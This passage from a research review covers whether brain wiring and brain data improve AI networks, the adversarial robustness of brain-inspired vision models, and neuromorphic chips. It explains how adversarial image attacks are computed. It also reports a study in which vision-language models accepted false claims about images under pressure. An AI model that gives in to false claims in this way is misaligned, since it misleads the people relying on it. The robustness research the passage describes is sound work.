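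Jin and colleagues' main comparison is in the fast turn, where FlyGM, the network with the real wiring, had an error of 8.29 degrees and the rewired control had an error of 13.55. But FlyGM used the measured connection strengths, while the rewired network had to treat all connections as equally strong. The fairer comparison is with the version of FlyGM that also had equal strengths, which had an error of 11.00 degrees. About half of the gap therefore came from the strengths.

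The real wiring still did better in all four conditions after this correction. Jin and colleagues conclude that its advantage grows as the task gets harder, but the table supports this only for the version with measured strengths. With equal strengths, the gap stays between about two and three degrees whatever the difficulty.

FlyGM also needed fewer training updates than the other networks to match the controller it was imitating. This is some evidence that brain wiring can speed up learning. However, that controller was an ordinary layered network, so engineers had already solved the task without a connectome. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that FlyGM needs more computing time per step and more memory than ordinary networks.

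### Addition and a 100-word language

Cho and colleagues compared their addition and language networks with rewired versions. For addition, they used the 5,151 sums of two whole numbers that total 100 or less. They trained on 3,584 and tested on 792 others, keeping pairs like 38 + 45 and 45 + 38 in the same set so that no test sum was a training sum reversed.

In an experiment by Cho and colleagues, a network wired like a real brain got 92.8% of the test sums right, against 67.9% for networks rewired so that each neuron kept the same number of connections. The real wiring's four training runs ranged from 78.8% to 99.1%, but even the worst beat the best rewired run, which scored 72.5%. However, the eight rewired runs used only three different shuffles, so the real wiring would rank first among the four networks a quarter of the time by luck.

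The language test had more shuffles. The network received two simulated sensations on a fly's legs, such as touches, one after the other, and learned to describe them. For each test question, Cho and colleagues made two scenes with the same events in opposite orders and wrote a description of each. The network scored a point only if it rated both correct matches between scene and description above both incorrect ones. Guessing would succeed one time in six.

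The network with the real wiring scored 71.4%. The 20 shuffled networks averaged 46.6%, and the best of them scored 58.9%. Ranking first among 21 is the strongest result this test could have given. On a subset of questions, replacing the sensations with those from another question cut the real network's score from 60.9% to 19.3%. The network was therefore using its sensory input and had not just learned which sentences were common.

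However, Cho and colleagues ran the 21-network comparison with the same input and output neurons they had used while developing their method. With those neurons, the real wiring led four shuffled networks by 26 percentage points. With three other choices of neurons, it led by 16, 15 and 12 points. The real wiring kept its advantage, but the 21-network comparison probably overstates its size.

Cho and colleagues also trained a conventional network in which every neuron connected to every other. It had about as many adjustable connection strengths but far fewer neurons, and it scored only 8.7%, which is worse than guessing. A result that poor suggests the training recipe did not suit the conventional network, so the comparison is weak evidence that a fly's layout would beat a well-designed conventional network.

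### Visual tasks

Results on vision are less favourable to the real wiring. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) attached a model of the fly's eye to the FlyWire map and trained the connection strengths on three tasks. The network had to tell blue from yellow, tell circles from stars, and judge which of two colours had more dots. After signals had passed through the network for three steps, the researchers read the answer from the mushroom body's Kenyon cells.

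They cared about how much wiring each network would need, because long nerve fibres cost an animal energy and space. They estimated this cost by multiplying the distance between each pair of connected neurons by the number of synapses between them, and adding up the results. Their four shuffled networks treated this cost differently:

- In the freely rewired network, each neuron kept its number of outputs but could connect to neurons anywhere in the brain.
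- In the pruned network, they rewired freely and then removed connections until the total cost matched the real brain's.
- In the distance-matched network, they shuffled synapses only among pairs of neurons about the same distance apart.
- In the last network, every neuron kept its partners, but the researchers redistributed its synapses among partners at similar distances.

All the networks mastered the colour task. On shapes, the real wiring scored 64% and the freely rewired network scored 70%, where guessing would score 50%. The pruned network also beat the real wiring, while the two networks that kept realistic distances did slightly worse than it. The networks ranked in the same order at counting dots.

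Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the fly's wiring is the most accurate of any with the same wiring cost. But the pruned network had the same total wiring cost and was more accurate. The real wiring beat only the shuffled networks that matched its mix of short and long connections. That advantage may matter a lot in evolution, but software doesn't have to grow long nerve fibres.

The shuffled networks probably did better because of their long connections. In the freely rewired network, nearly all neurons were active by the second step, so more of them could contribute to the answer, which was read after the third step. The real wiring might do relatively better with more steps. The researchers also made only one network of each shuffled kind, so the gaps of a few points might change with another shuffle.

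In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) found that an apparent advantage of real wiring came from an unfair starting point. Dhiman tested Lappalainen and colleagues' fly-vision network on reporting the direction of a moving edge. At first, both the real network and a random one started with values already trained on the real wiring. After five training steps, the real network's error was 0.514 and the random network's was 0.698. The difference vanished when Dhiman started both from the same untrained values.

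Dhiman then compared the real network with five rewired controls that kept each neuron's number of connections, again starting from untrained values, and repeated each comparison three times. After five steps, the average errors were 0.516 for the real wiring and 0.517 for the controls. An earlier difference in neuron activity also disappeared. The real network still ran slightly faster, which Dhiman thinks may depend on how the software stores the connections in memory.

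Starting values are an important confound that comparisons of wiring should remove. But Dhiman's experiment is a weak test of whether real wiring helps a fully trained network, because training lasted only five or ten steps. The networks described each direction with two coordinates. If the error is an average over the two, as is usual, a network that always answered zero would have an error of 0.5. All the networks that started from untrained values had errors close to that, so they may have learned almost nothing.

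Dhiman's controls were also only partly shuffled. The 250,000 swaps could have moved at most a third of the roughly 1.5 million connections, and by the formula given earlier, they would have moved about 28%. Partial shuffling can still do damage, as it did in the fly's compass circuit, but it makes any true difference harder to detect.

### The compass and the worm

Md Ali Ashraf Yad compared how well real and rewired versions of the fly's compass circuit could store a direction after a brief input. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, a later paper by Yad and Nazifa Tabassum Nabila, summarises the results. The real wiring had a median error of 1.7 degrees, beating 29 of 30 random networks but only 24 of 30 degree-preserving ones. Based on these rankings, results this good would occur by chance about 6% and 23% of the time, respectively.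 Yad concluded that the test had not established an advantage over degree-preserving wiring.

The real and shuffled networks stored the direction differently. When Yad and Nabila plotted the compass neurons' activity for every heading, the real wiring gave a nearly round ring, while thoroughly shuffled wiring gave a distorted loop. But the shuffled networks were just as sensitive to a 1% change in all the connection strengths, so the rounder ring did not make the real network sturdier. In one test, shuffling a quarter of the connections while keeping each neuron's number of connections the same raised the error to 19.7 degrees. This makes it harder to explain why six shuffled networks did at least as well as the real wiring, and suggests that results vary a lot from one shuffle to the next.

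Other studies, like McAllister and colleagues' work with echo state networks, use reservoir computing, which trains only the output layer. Training takes little compute, but the results depend heavily on a few settings the researcher chooses, such as how strongly the input drives the network and how quickly old activity fades. Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, tested the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* under 96 combinations of settings. They measured how well the network remembered past inputs, how well it transformed them, and how differently it responded to different inputs.

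Shuffling the worm's connections or their strengths raised average performance but made it vary more across combinations of settings. The shuffled networks were also worse at forgetting old inputs, so two different input histories still produced different activity even when the most recent inputs were identical. An engineer might prefer a shuffled network if the settings can be tuned and the worm's network if they can't.

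Part of this trade-off may come from a standard adjustment that researchers make before testing. They scale all of a network's connections to bring its spectral radius, a measure of how strongly activity feeds back through the network, to a chosen value, usually close to 1. Suppose the spectral radius is 40 for the real network and 20 for a shuffled one. To bring both to 1, researchers divide the real network's connections by 40 and the shuffled network's by 20, so a connection with the same synapse count ends up twice as strong in the shuffled network.

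Churchland and colleagues found that networks with a lower spectral radius before scaling performed better but were less stable. They acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effects of wiring and scaling. The direction of the result also depended on the connection strengths. When they gave every connection the same strength but kept its sign, shuffling lowered performance and made it more stable.

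Guragain, Kakalis and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *The Whale That Outswam Evolution*, kept the layout of six species' brain maps and searched for better connection strengths. The best search method imitates how humpback whales hunt. In one test, the network had to reproduce each of its past 50 inputs, for a maximum score of 50. The worm's network scored 1.4 with its natural connection strengths and 23.9 on new inputs after the search. The search also improved the networks of a fly, mouse, rat, macaque and human. The human map covers 83 brain regions, not individual neurons.

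Guragain and colleagues argue that the natural connection strengths are still a valuable starting point, because searches that started from random strengths did no better than the natural ones. However, they tested random starts with only one of their four search methods, the weakest when starting from natural strengths, and gave it 1,000 tries. Their main experiments compared different strengths on the same layout, so the results show that a brain's measured strengths can be far from the best for an artificial task, but not whether its layout is better than a shuffled one.

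### Fly walking: rhythm and coordination

The study by Guan and colleagues has the strictest controls and does not train its networks. They took the leg-moving part of the nerve cord from two maps of male flies, MaleCNS (10,173 neurons in this part) and the older MANC (10,440). They set each connection's strength to its synapse count, stimulated two neurons that make a living fly walk forward, and recorded the activity of the motor neurons. The model has no body, so no trained controller could produce the results.

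Walking requires rhythm, but it also requires opposing muscles to take turns. To bend a joint, the muscle that flexes it has to contract while the muscle that extends it relaxes. Guan and colleagues measured rhythm by how regularly individual motor neurons' activity rose and fell. They measured coordination with a score over 20 pairs of opposing muscle groups:

*S* = (1/20) Σₚ *G*ₚ × (−ρₚ)

Here ρₚ is the correlation between the activity of the two groups in pair *p*. It is −1 if they alternate perfectly and +1 if they are always active together. *G*ₚ is 1 if both groups are clearly active and 0 otherwise. A perfect score is therefore 1, and a negative score means opposing muscles tend to pull at the same time.

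Each network had three adjustable numbers, which set the overall strength of connections, the relative strength of inhibition, and the strength of the stimulation. Guan and colleagues tried 132 combinations for each network and kept the one with the best coordination score, so the shuffled networks got as much tuning as the real one. They then ran each network 20 more times, for 60 simulated seconds with different random noise each time.

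Coordination depended on the real wiring, but rhythm did not. Nine of the 30 main shuffled versions of MaleCNS and 14 of the 30 shuffled versions of MANC were at least as rhythmic as the real network.

| Map | Coordination, real wiring | Best shuffled network |
|---|---|---|
| MaleCNS | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| MANC | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The real MaleCNS network scored far below 1 mainly because only nine of the 20 pairs were active. Those nine averaged about 0.7. The real wiring also beat ten shuffled networks that kept the same number of two-way connections. Its advantage was clearest at the joint between the leg and the body, where the real network scored 0.71 and the best shuffled one scored 0.22.

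Guan and colleagues traced the coordination to reciprocal innervation, a pattern that the physiologist Charles Sherrington described more than a century ago. In this pattern, a neuron that excites one muscle group also excites an inhibitory neuron that suppresses the opposing group. They calculated how strongly each neuron affected both groups, directly or through one other neuron. In the real wiring, neurons that excited one group tended to suppress the other, whereas in all of the shuffled networks they tended to push both groups the same way.

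They also tested the explanation directly by swapping inputs between the motor neurons of opposing muscles at each joint, so that some signals meant for the flexor went to the extensor. As a comparison, they swapped inputs among motor neurons of the same muscle group. Swapping between opposing groups reduced the MaleCNS coordination score from 0.31 to about −0.07, but the rhythm persisted. Swapping within a group preserved 81–96% of the score in the two maps.

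Such swaps also changed each motor neuron's total input, which might have caused the loss. When Guan and colleagues kept these totals nearly constant, the MaleCNS score fell only to 55% of its original value, just missing their target of half. They then found that this version had moved only about half as much input between opposing groups as the first one. They designed another version that moved as much as the first and set its success criteria before running it. Coordination collapsed again, although the typical motor neuron's total excitation and inhibition changed by only 2–4%.

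The MANC results were weaker. The last experiment destroyed coordination there too, but it also silenced more motor neurons than the team's criteria allowed. The real MaleCNS network stayed coordinated throughout five-minute runs, but the real MANC network often slipped into a fast, uncoordinated rhythm. By the end, 45% of its runs were still coordinated, compared with 10% and 0% for the two strongest shuffled networks.

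The model also assumes that the transmitter glutamate inhibits these neurons. In earlier, shorter simulations that assumed it excites them, the real wiring lost its advantage over some of the controls. The team also reports a failed test, in which they used the model to predict whether stimulating each of 12 groups of related neurons would extend or bend the leg. The real network got seven right, and shuffled networks got between four and ten. A simple rule based on which transmitter each group releases got nine. Every shuffled network keeps the transmitters, so the test could not detect whether the wiring mattered.

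In some simulated flies, circuits in the nerve cord produced a leg rhythm. That rhythm is weak evidence that the model has captured how a fly walks, because scrambled wiring often produces one too.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Task | Training | Strictest control | Shuffled networks | Result for real wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Steering a simulated fly | Full | Degree-preserving | One kind of rewiring | Better, by less after matching strengths |
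| Cho and colleagues | Addition | Up to 100 passes through the data | Degree-preserving | 3 | Better |
| Cho and colleagues | 100-word language | Fixed budget | Degree-preserving | 20 | Better |
| Correig-Fraga and colleagues | Colour, shape, number | Up to 100 passes through the data | Distance-matched | 1 of each of 4 kinds | Beat two kinds, lost to two |
| Dhiman | Direction of motion | 5 or 10 steps | Degree-preserving, partly shuffled | 5 | No difference |
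| Yad | Remembering a heading | Full | Degree-preserving | 30 | Beat 24 of 30 |
| Churchland and colleagues | Memory and signal processing | Output only | Degree-preserving | 200 trials per condition | Worse on average, more stable |
| Guan and colleagues | Leg rhythm and coordination | None | Leg and lineage | 30 per map, plus 10 for MaleCNS | No better at rhythm, better at coordination |

Studies disagree largely because they measure different things. Broad properties, such as whether a network oscillates or its memory capacity, seem to depend mostly on general statistics that shuffling preserves. Which signals reach which neurons depends on the exact connections. Guan and colleagues cite a model of a fly larva's brain that showed the same split. Models of adult flies also fit this pattern, since shuffling Shiu and colleagues' model almost abolished the feeding response to sugar. An animal's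 wiring therefore matters most when a model has to do what that animal does, using the animal's own inputs and outputs and little training.

This explanation does not cover Cho and colleagues' results, because a fly has no circuit for addition. The trade-off that Churchland and colleagues found may partly explain those results. Cho and colleagues trained all their networks with one fixed set of settings. If real wiring works reasonably well under many settings and shuffled wiring works well under only a few, a single set would tend to make the real wiring look better. Tuning the settings separately for each network might close the gap. This is speculation, because Churchland and colleagues studied a worm and trained only the output, but it is easy to test.

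Short training, however, could exaggerate the benefit of brain-like wiring, because a network with helpful wiring might learn faster without ending up better. FlyGM did learn faster than its rivals. Cho and colleagues trained each network on addition until it stopped improving on held-out sums or had made 100 passes through the data, so a slow start is unlikely to explain the whole gap there. They gave the language networks a fixed amount of training, so the shuffled ones might have caught up if trained for longer.

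No study yet combines full training, a separate search for settings, many shuffled networks, and controls that preserve cell roles and two-way connections. Cho and colleagues' networks would be a good place to try this combination, since their advantage is the largest and their addition test has the fewest shuffled networks.

### How far these tasks are from general intelligence

The tasks are small and simple. Cho and colleagues trained the strengths of 25.6 million connections in one network to add numbers. A separate network answers questions about leg sensations in sentences built from templates, and it almost always failed when two descriptions differed only in the speed of an event. Cho and colleagues say that scaling up to natural language is an open question.

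Shuffled controls help scientists find out whether a fly's particular wiring matters, but an AI developer also needs to know whether that wiring beats the best conventional network that costs the same to train and run. FlyGM beat an ordinary layered network at controlling a fly's body, the job fly brains evolved to do. None of these studies tested fly wiring against a leading language model design on ordinary text, and Cho and colleagues' conventional network did worse than guessing.

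The wiring of a mammal's brain might help more with tasks that mammals are good at. Testing that would require a map of far more than a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, and the worm and fly results give little basis for predicting the outcome. Even for flies, the largest measured advantages came from networks trained on only a few thousand sums or a few million words and symbols. A general feature such as two-way connections could explain these advantages, and engineers could then add that feature to a conventional network without copying the rest of the fly's wiring.

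## Are vision systems modelled on the brain harder to fool?

Some are. Small image classifiers became harder to fool when researchers trained them to match recordings from the human visual cortex. But adversarial training, an engineering method that uses no brain data, has made much larger classifiers strongly resistant. A network with a fly's wiring was easier to fool than similar networks without it.

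### How attacks work and how researchers score them

An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a model. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) altered a photograph of a llama so slightly that it looked unchanged, and their network labelled it a Komodo lizard with 99.6% confidence.

An attacker finds such a change by calculation. Let *x* be the image, *y* its correct label and *f* the network, and let the loss *L* measure how wrong the network's answer is. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes

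*L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*)

as large as possible while moving no colour value by more than a budget, ε. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows a change of four steps. In the most common attack, projected gradient descent, a computer works out which direction of change in each value raises the loss, takes a small step that way, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats.

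Tiny changes to an image can fool a network because there are so many of them. Suppose a network multiplied each colour value by +*w* or −*w* and added up the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If random noise moved each one up or down by ε, most of the changes would cancel, and the total would typically shift by about 388ε*w*, since 388 is roughly the square root of 150,528. An attacker who moved every value by ε in the harmful direction would shift the total by 150,528ε*w*, about 388 times as much. Real networks are more complicated, but they behave roughly like this for small changes to any one image.

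Robust accuracy is the share of images a model still gets right under attack. Researchers often measure it at several attack budgets and summarize the results as the area under the curve of accuracy against budget.

A weak attack can make a fragile model look robust. In gradient masking, for example, the model's output gives a misleading signal about which changes to the image raise the loss, so the attack fails even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Many researchers therefore use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which needs no access to the network's internal calculations.

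### Building in the first stage of vision

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues built VOneNet, an image classifier whose first stage is a model of V1 that stays fixed while the later layers are trained. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes its design. The image first passes through filters that each respond to stripes of a certain width and angle in one part of the picture. The filters' widths, angles and sizes come from measurements of real V1 neurons. Half of the 512 filter channels imitate "simple" cells, which respond to stripes in an exact position, and half imitate "complex" cells, which respond even if the stripes shift slightly. The stage then adds random noise like that of real neurons.

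Dapello and colleagues reported that VOneNet resisted adversarial attacks and ordinary image damage better than standard networks, with no loss of accuracy on normal images. The benefits depended on the choice of filters. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) reports that removing the filters for the finest detail made a network more robust to blur but less robust to attacks.

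The gain against attacks is now in doubt. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tried to test seven VOneNets with AutoAttack, but it could not run on any of them. They attribute this to altered or masked gradients and suspect that earlier tests overestimated the networks' robustness. The networks' resistance to strong attacks is therefore unconfirmed, though the failed runs do not show that they are fragile.

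### Training a network to match brain activity

Researchers can also train a network to respond to images as a brain does, without changing its design. In an early version, researchers trained one network both to classify images and to predict recordings from a macaque's V1. Shao, Ma and colleagues applied the idea to a series of areas in the human brain and called it neural guidance.

They used scans of a person who had looked at 9,841 photographs in a functional MRI scanner, which measures changes in blood flow as a sign of neural activity. Because training a classifier takes many more images, they first built a stand-in for each brain area, a network that predicts how the area would respond to any picture. They then trained a classifier to name the object in an image and match the stand-in's response at the same time, by minimising

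classification error + α × (network's response − brain area's predicted response)²,

where α sets how much the match counts. The classifier was a small standard network, ResNet-18, and it chose among 50 categories.

They trained seven such classifiers, each guided by a different area of the ventral visual stream, a pathway from V1 towards the temporal lobe that the brain uses to recognise objects. Four comparison networks tested other explanations:

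- One had no guidance.
- One matched random signals from an untrained stand-in.
- Two matched genuine V1 or temporal-occipital responses, but to the wrong images.

All seven guided networks were harder to fool than the four comparison networks, which were about equally easy to fool. Guidance from V1 and the next area, V2, produced similar gains. The gains were larger with area V4, larger still with three later areas, and largest with the temporal-occipital area. This order held under five kinds of attack, including AutoAttack, and when the researchers reused the networks to write image captions. Scans of three other people produced a similar order. The gains were smaller on a set of low-resolution images.

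The shuffled controls received realistic brain signals unrelated to the image and gained nothing, so the benefit must come from information about the image in the brain's response, not from an extra task or extra noise in training. The rise along the pathway is harder to interpret because the temporal-occipital area also had the clearest scanner signal and the most accurate stand-in. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of its advantage.

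Two years later, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested a popular explanation for the gain. Standard networks rely heavily on fine texture, which attackers can easily disturb, while people rely on coarser features, so guidance might work simply by making networks rely on coarser features too. One band of medium detail, which people use to recognise objects, looked especially promising. The more a guided network relied on that band, the more robust it was (rank correlation 0.98).

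The researchers then created the same preference without brain data by scrambling the other levels of detail in 30% or 50% of the training images, so that only the chosen band carried useful information. Networks trained to prefer the medium band became easier to fool, despite the near-perfect correlation. A preference for very coarse detail helped a little. When training closely matched that of the guided networks, one version shifted towards coarse detail up to four times as far as they did, but it was only about as robust as a network guided by one of the intermediate areas.

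Shao and colleagues think the benefit comes from how the brain arranges images relative to one another, with views of the same object close together and well separated from views of other objects. They cite earlier work in which training a network on only the coarse outline of that arrangement also improved robustness. If that holds up, engineers might get much of the benefit without copying any of the brain's circuits.

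### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard engineering defence. At each step, a computer alters the training images to fool the network, then trains the network to label the altered versions correctly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes four classifiers trained this way, each of which chooses among 1,000 categories. On images altered in this way, the accuracy of an unprotected classifier can fall to the level of guessing.

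| Classifier | Adjustable parameters | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under AutoAttack, budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

These figures can't be compared directly with those for neural guidance, which come from smaller networks and 50 categories. Shao and colleagues compared their guided networks with unguided ones and with networks smoothed by a standard technique, but not with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training has the stronger record at scale, but none of these studies compared the two methods directly. A fair test would train the same large network with each method separately and with both together, then attack every version with AutoAttack.

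Adversarial training also takes much more computation. The three-step attack used to train the four classifiers above roughly quadruples the amount needed for each training image. Guidance adds much less once the stand-ins exist, so it might still be useful if its gains held up in larger networks.

### Does resemblance to the brain predict robustness?

If resemblance to the brain generally made models robust, more brain-like models should be harder to fool even when nobody trained them to match a brain. Hoak and colleagues tested this in 118 image models. They used each model's scores from Brain-Score, a library of tests that compare models with brain recordings and human behaviour, and attacked each model with AutoAttack at budgets of up to 1/255.

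Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the differences in robust accuracy between models, a correlation of about 0.36. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7% for the smallest attacks and had no statistically significant relationship with robustness for larger ones. Ordinary engineering tests, such as recognising distorted images, explained up to 27%. Some individual tests were much stronger predictors than the averages, especially those that measured how a model responds to texture or whether it identifies objects by shape. This fits a side result from the neural-guidance work, in which guided networks were more likely than ordinary ones to label a picture "llama" when it had the outline of a llama and the texture of broccoli.

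These 118 models differ in design, size and training data, and any of these differences could hide or imitate an effect of brain-likeness. The result is therefore weaker evidence about cause than the guidance experiments, but it suggests that a model's average brain-similarity score is a poor guide to its security.

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, asked the reverse question, whether making a model robust makes it more like a brain. They used recordings from 100 neurons in each of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images of eight kinds of object. For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, they found the combination of neurons that best separated the two. This gave each image a score for how car-like the monkey's brain activity was. They scored artificial networks the same way and measured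 how closely any two sets of scores agreed from image to image.

The two monkeys' scores correlated at 0.57. On average, 43 standard networks correlated with the monkeys at 0.29, and nine adversarially trained networks at 0.27. The adversarially trained networks agreed closely with one another, at 0.69, so their training seems to lead them to a shared solution that differs from the monkeys'. Thirteen networks trained on larger or more varied image collections matched the monkeys no better, at 0.24. The exact values are uncertain because there were only two monkeys, but they give no sign that robust networks see the way monkeys do.

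### Robust models still sort images differently from people

A network can be robust without agreeing with people about what things are. In November 2026 Reznik and colleagues tested the four adversarially trained classifiers on images designed to make them disagree. An image generator produced object-like pictures, and a search program adjusted each one until two classifiers confidently gave it different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 images.

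Each of four classifiers matched a person's choice 48.6–51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another of the four, which is no better than chance. The majority choice of the other people who saw the same image matched 85.0–86.8% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because the two being compared always gave opposite answers and each human choice therefore agreed with exactly one of them. However, the method did not require all four to score so close to 50%, and none stood out as closer to human judgement.

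Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that had no part in making the images. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these models did not agree with people noticeably more often. The images were deliberately unusual, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary photographs.

Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training only teaches a model to keep its answer steady when the images in its training set are changed slightly. It does not teach the model where to draw the line between categories for more unusual images. A robust classifier may therefore label a tampered photograph correctly but misjudge a scene that people find easy to interpret.

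### Copying a fly's wiring

*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, another November 2026 study, tested whether copying the brain's wiring helps, using the fly-vision network of Lappalainen and colleagues. Simulated objects flew towards the network and either hit it or passed by. A small trained decoder predicted which would happen from the activity of the network's motion-detecting neurons. The attacks altered the pattern on the object's surface, so the alteration moved and grew with the object.

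The researchers compared the fly network with two others that had the same equations and cell types but not the measured wiring. The first had about five times as many connections as the fly network. They made the second by removing connections from the first until it had as many as the fly network, then training it further. They also tested RAFT, an engineered system for tracking motion in video. Each score in the next table is the average accuracy over a range of attack strengths, and a score of 1 would mean that the attacks had no effect.

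| Network | Computation, in billions of operations | Score when attacks limit the total change | Score when attacks limit the change at each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| No measured wiring, same number of connections | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| No measured wiring, more connections | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| RAFT, 12 rounds of refinement | 27,402 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The fly network was the easiest of the four to fool, but it did well against ordinary disturbances such as flicker, fog and a shaking camera, where it and both networks without measured wiring scored at least 0.87. It also needed about 147,000 times less computation than RAFT. The network with the same number of connections needed just as little, so the reduction seems to come from having few connections, whatever their pattern.

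The researchers tested only one trained network of each kind. Training also set about 1.5 million values in the network with matched connections and only 734 in the fly network, which may account for some of the gap. Neither comparison network was a shuffled version of the real wiring, so the result does not isolate the effect of the fly's particular connections.

The study also showed that the fly network is vulnerable to reverse-phi, an illusion that affects real flies. A moving pattern swaps light for dark between one moment and the next, and both flies and people see it move backwards. The fly's motion detectors compare the light at one point with the light at a neighbouring point slightly later by multiplying the two signals. If brighter than average is +1 and darker is −1, a bright object that expands past an inner point and then an outer one gives +1 × +1 = +1, which signals outward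 motion. If the object turns dark in between, the result is +1 × −1 = −1, which signals inward motion.

The adversarial patterns worked in the same way. To confirm this, the researchers designed a pattern to reverse the comparison without using the network. The network's estimated chance of a collision fell to about 0.3, although the object was on course to hit. A faithful copy of a visual system may therefore have the same illusions, and someone who knows them could use them to fool it.

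### Resisting false claims about a picture

People can also mislead a model with words. In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3* (April 2026), Shah, Singh and colleagues tested 12 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They gave each model 6,400 false claims, such as that a visible dog was not there, and pressed harder in a second message if the model disagreed. They also measured how well each model's image-processing part predicted brain scans of eight people.

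Models that better predicted activity in early visual areas, mainly V1 to V3, tended to give in to false claims less often. The correlation was −0.44, so resemblance to these areas accounted for about 19% of the variation between models. When the models' scores were shuffled at random, a correlation at least this negative occurred about 7% of the time. The correlation with resemblance to the whole visual cortex was weaker and not statistically significant. The strongest correlation, −0.60, was for claims that a visible object was absent. It was the only one of 30 combinations of brain area and type of claim to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it was no longer significant after Shah and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

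Individual models also weaken the case. Qwen2-VL-2B resembled the early visual areas most closely of all 12 models but still accepted 73% of the false claims, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B resembled them slightly less and accepted 8.5%. Three models each agreed with exactly 80.7% of the opening claims, which suggests they may have been agreeing by default without using the picture. A correlation of 0.98 proved misleading in the medium-detail experiment, which is a reason for caution about a correlation of −0.44 among 12 models.

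None of these studies shows that brain-likeness protects frontier models, the most capable systems from the leading AI companies. The guided networks were small classifiers, and the largest vision-language model that Shah and colleagues tested had 10 billion parameters. Scoring a model for brain resemblance requires access to its internal activity, so outside researchers can't do it for closed models such as Google's Gemini, though the companies that own them could.

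## Have brain-inspired chips and learning rules made AI faster to build or cheaper to run?

Engineers can also borrow the way brains compute and learn, without using any animal's wiring or recordings. The main motive for brain-inspired chips is to save energy. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) put the brain's power at roughly 20 watts and the electricity for training one leading language model at around 50 gigawatt-hours, enough to run 9,500 brains for 30 years. The comparison favors the brain, because a trained model can serve millions of people and because the brain's figure leaves out the evolution that shaped its starting design.

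Some brain-inspired chips use much less energy than ordinary ones on particular tasks, mostly because they keep memory close to the arithmetic. It is much less clear that copying the brain's spikes also saves energy, because most published savings are calculated rather than measured. Companies still train their leading models on conventional chips.

### How neuromorphic chips work

Ordinary computers have separate memory and processors, and moving a number between them can take far more energy than calculating with it. According to *STEP* (2025), a benchmark for spiking networks, fetching one bit from a 16-megabyte on-chip memory takes 3.12 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). Fetching a 32-bit number therefore takes about 100 pJ, roughly 20 times the 4.6 pJ needed to multiply it by another number and add the result to a running total.

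A neuromorphic chip divides the work among many small cores, each with its own memory for the neurons and connection strengths it handles. The cores do little until a signal arrives. When a neuron spikes, the chip sends a short message to the cores that hold its targets, and those cores look up the connection strengths and add them to the targets' voltages. They don't need to multiply, because a spike is either present or absent. Silent neurons add almost nothing to the chip's energy use.

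Intel's Loihi 2 chip, released in 2021, has about 120 brain-inspired cores. Intel combined 1,152 of the chips in Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven. Zhejiang University in China has built its own brain-inspired machines, called Darwin.

| Machine | Year | Neurons it can simulate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pohoiki Springs (Intel) | 2020 | 100 million | Under 500 W |
| Darwin Mouse | 2020 | 120 million | 350–500 W |
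| Hala Point (Intel) | 2024 | 1.15 billion | Up to 2,600 W |
| Darwin Monkey | 2025 | Over 2 billion | About 2,000 W |

Intel compares Hala Point's neuron count with that of an owl's brain, but this is the machine's capacity, and it does not contain a model of an owl's brain. It also has only about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with more than 1,000 in a person, and it would take about 780 Hala Points to hold a human brain's 100 trillion synapses. Running costs depend on how much useful work a machine does, so its power rating alone is a poor guide to them. Data Center Dynamics reported Intel's peak figure of 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt.

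SpiNNaker 2, designed in Dresden and Manchester, puts 152 small general-purpose processors on each chip and simulates the neurons in software. This makes the neuron equations easy to change, but it is less efficient than using dedicated circuits. In 2025 Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico installed a version that can simulate 150–180 million neurons.

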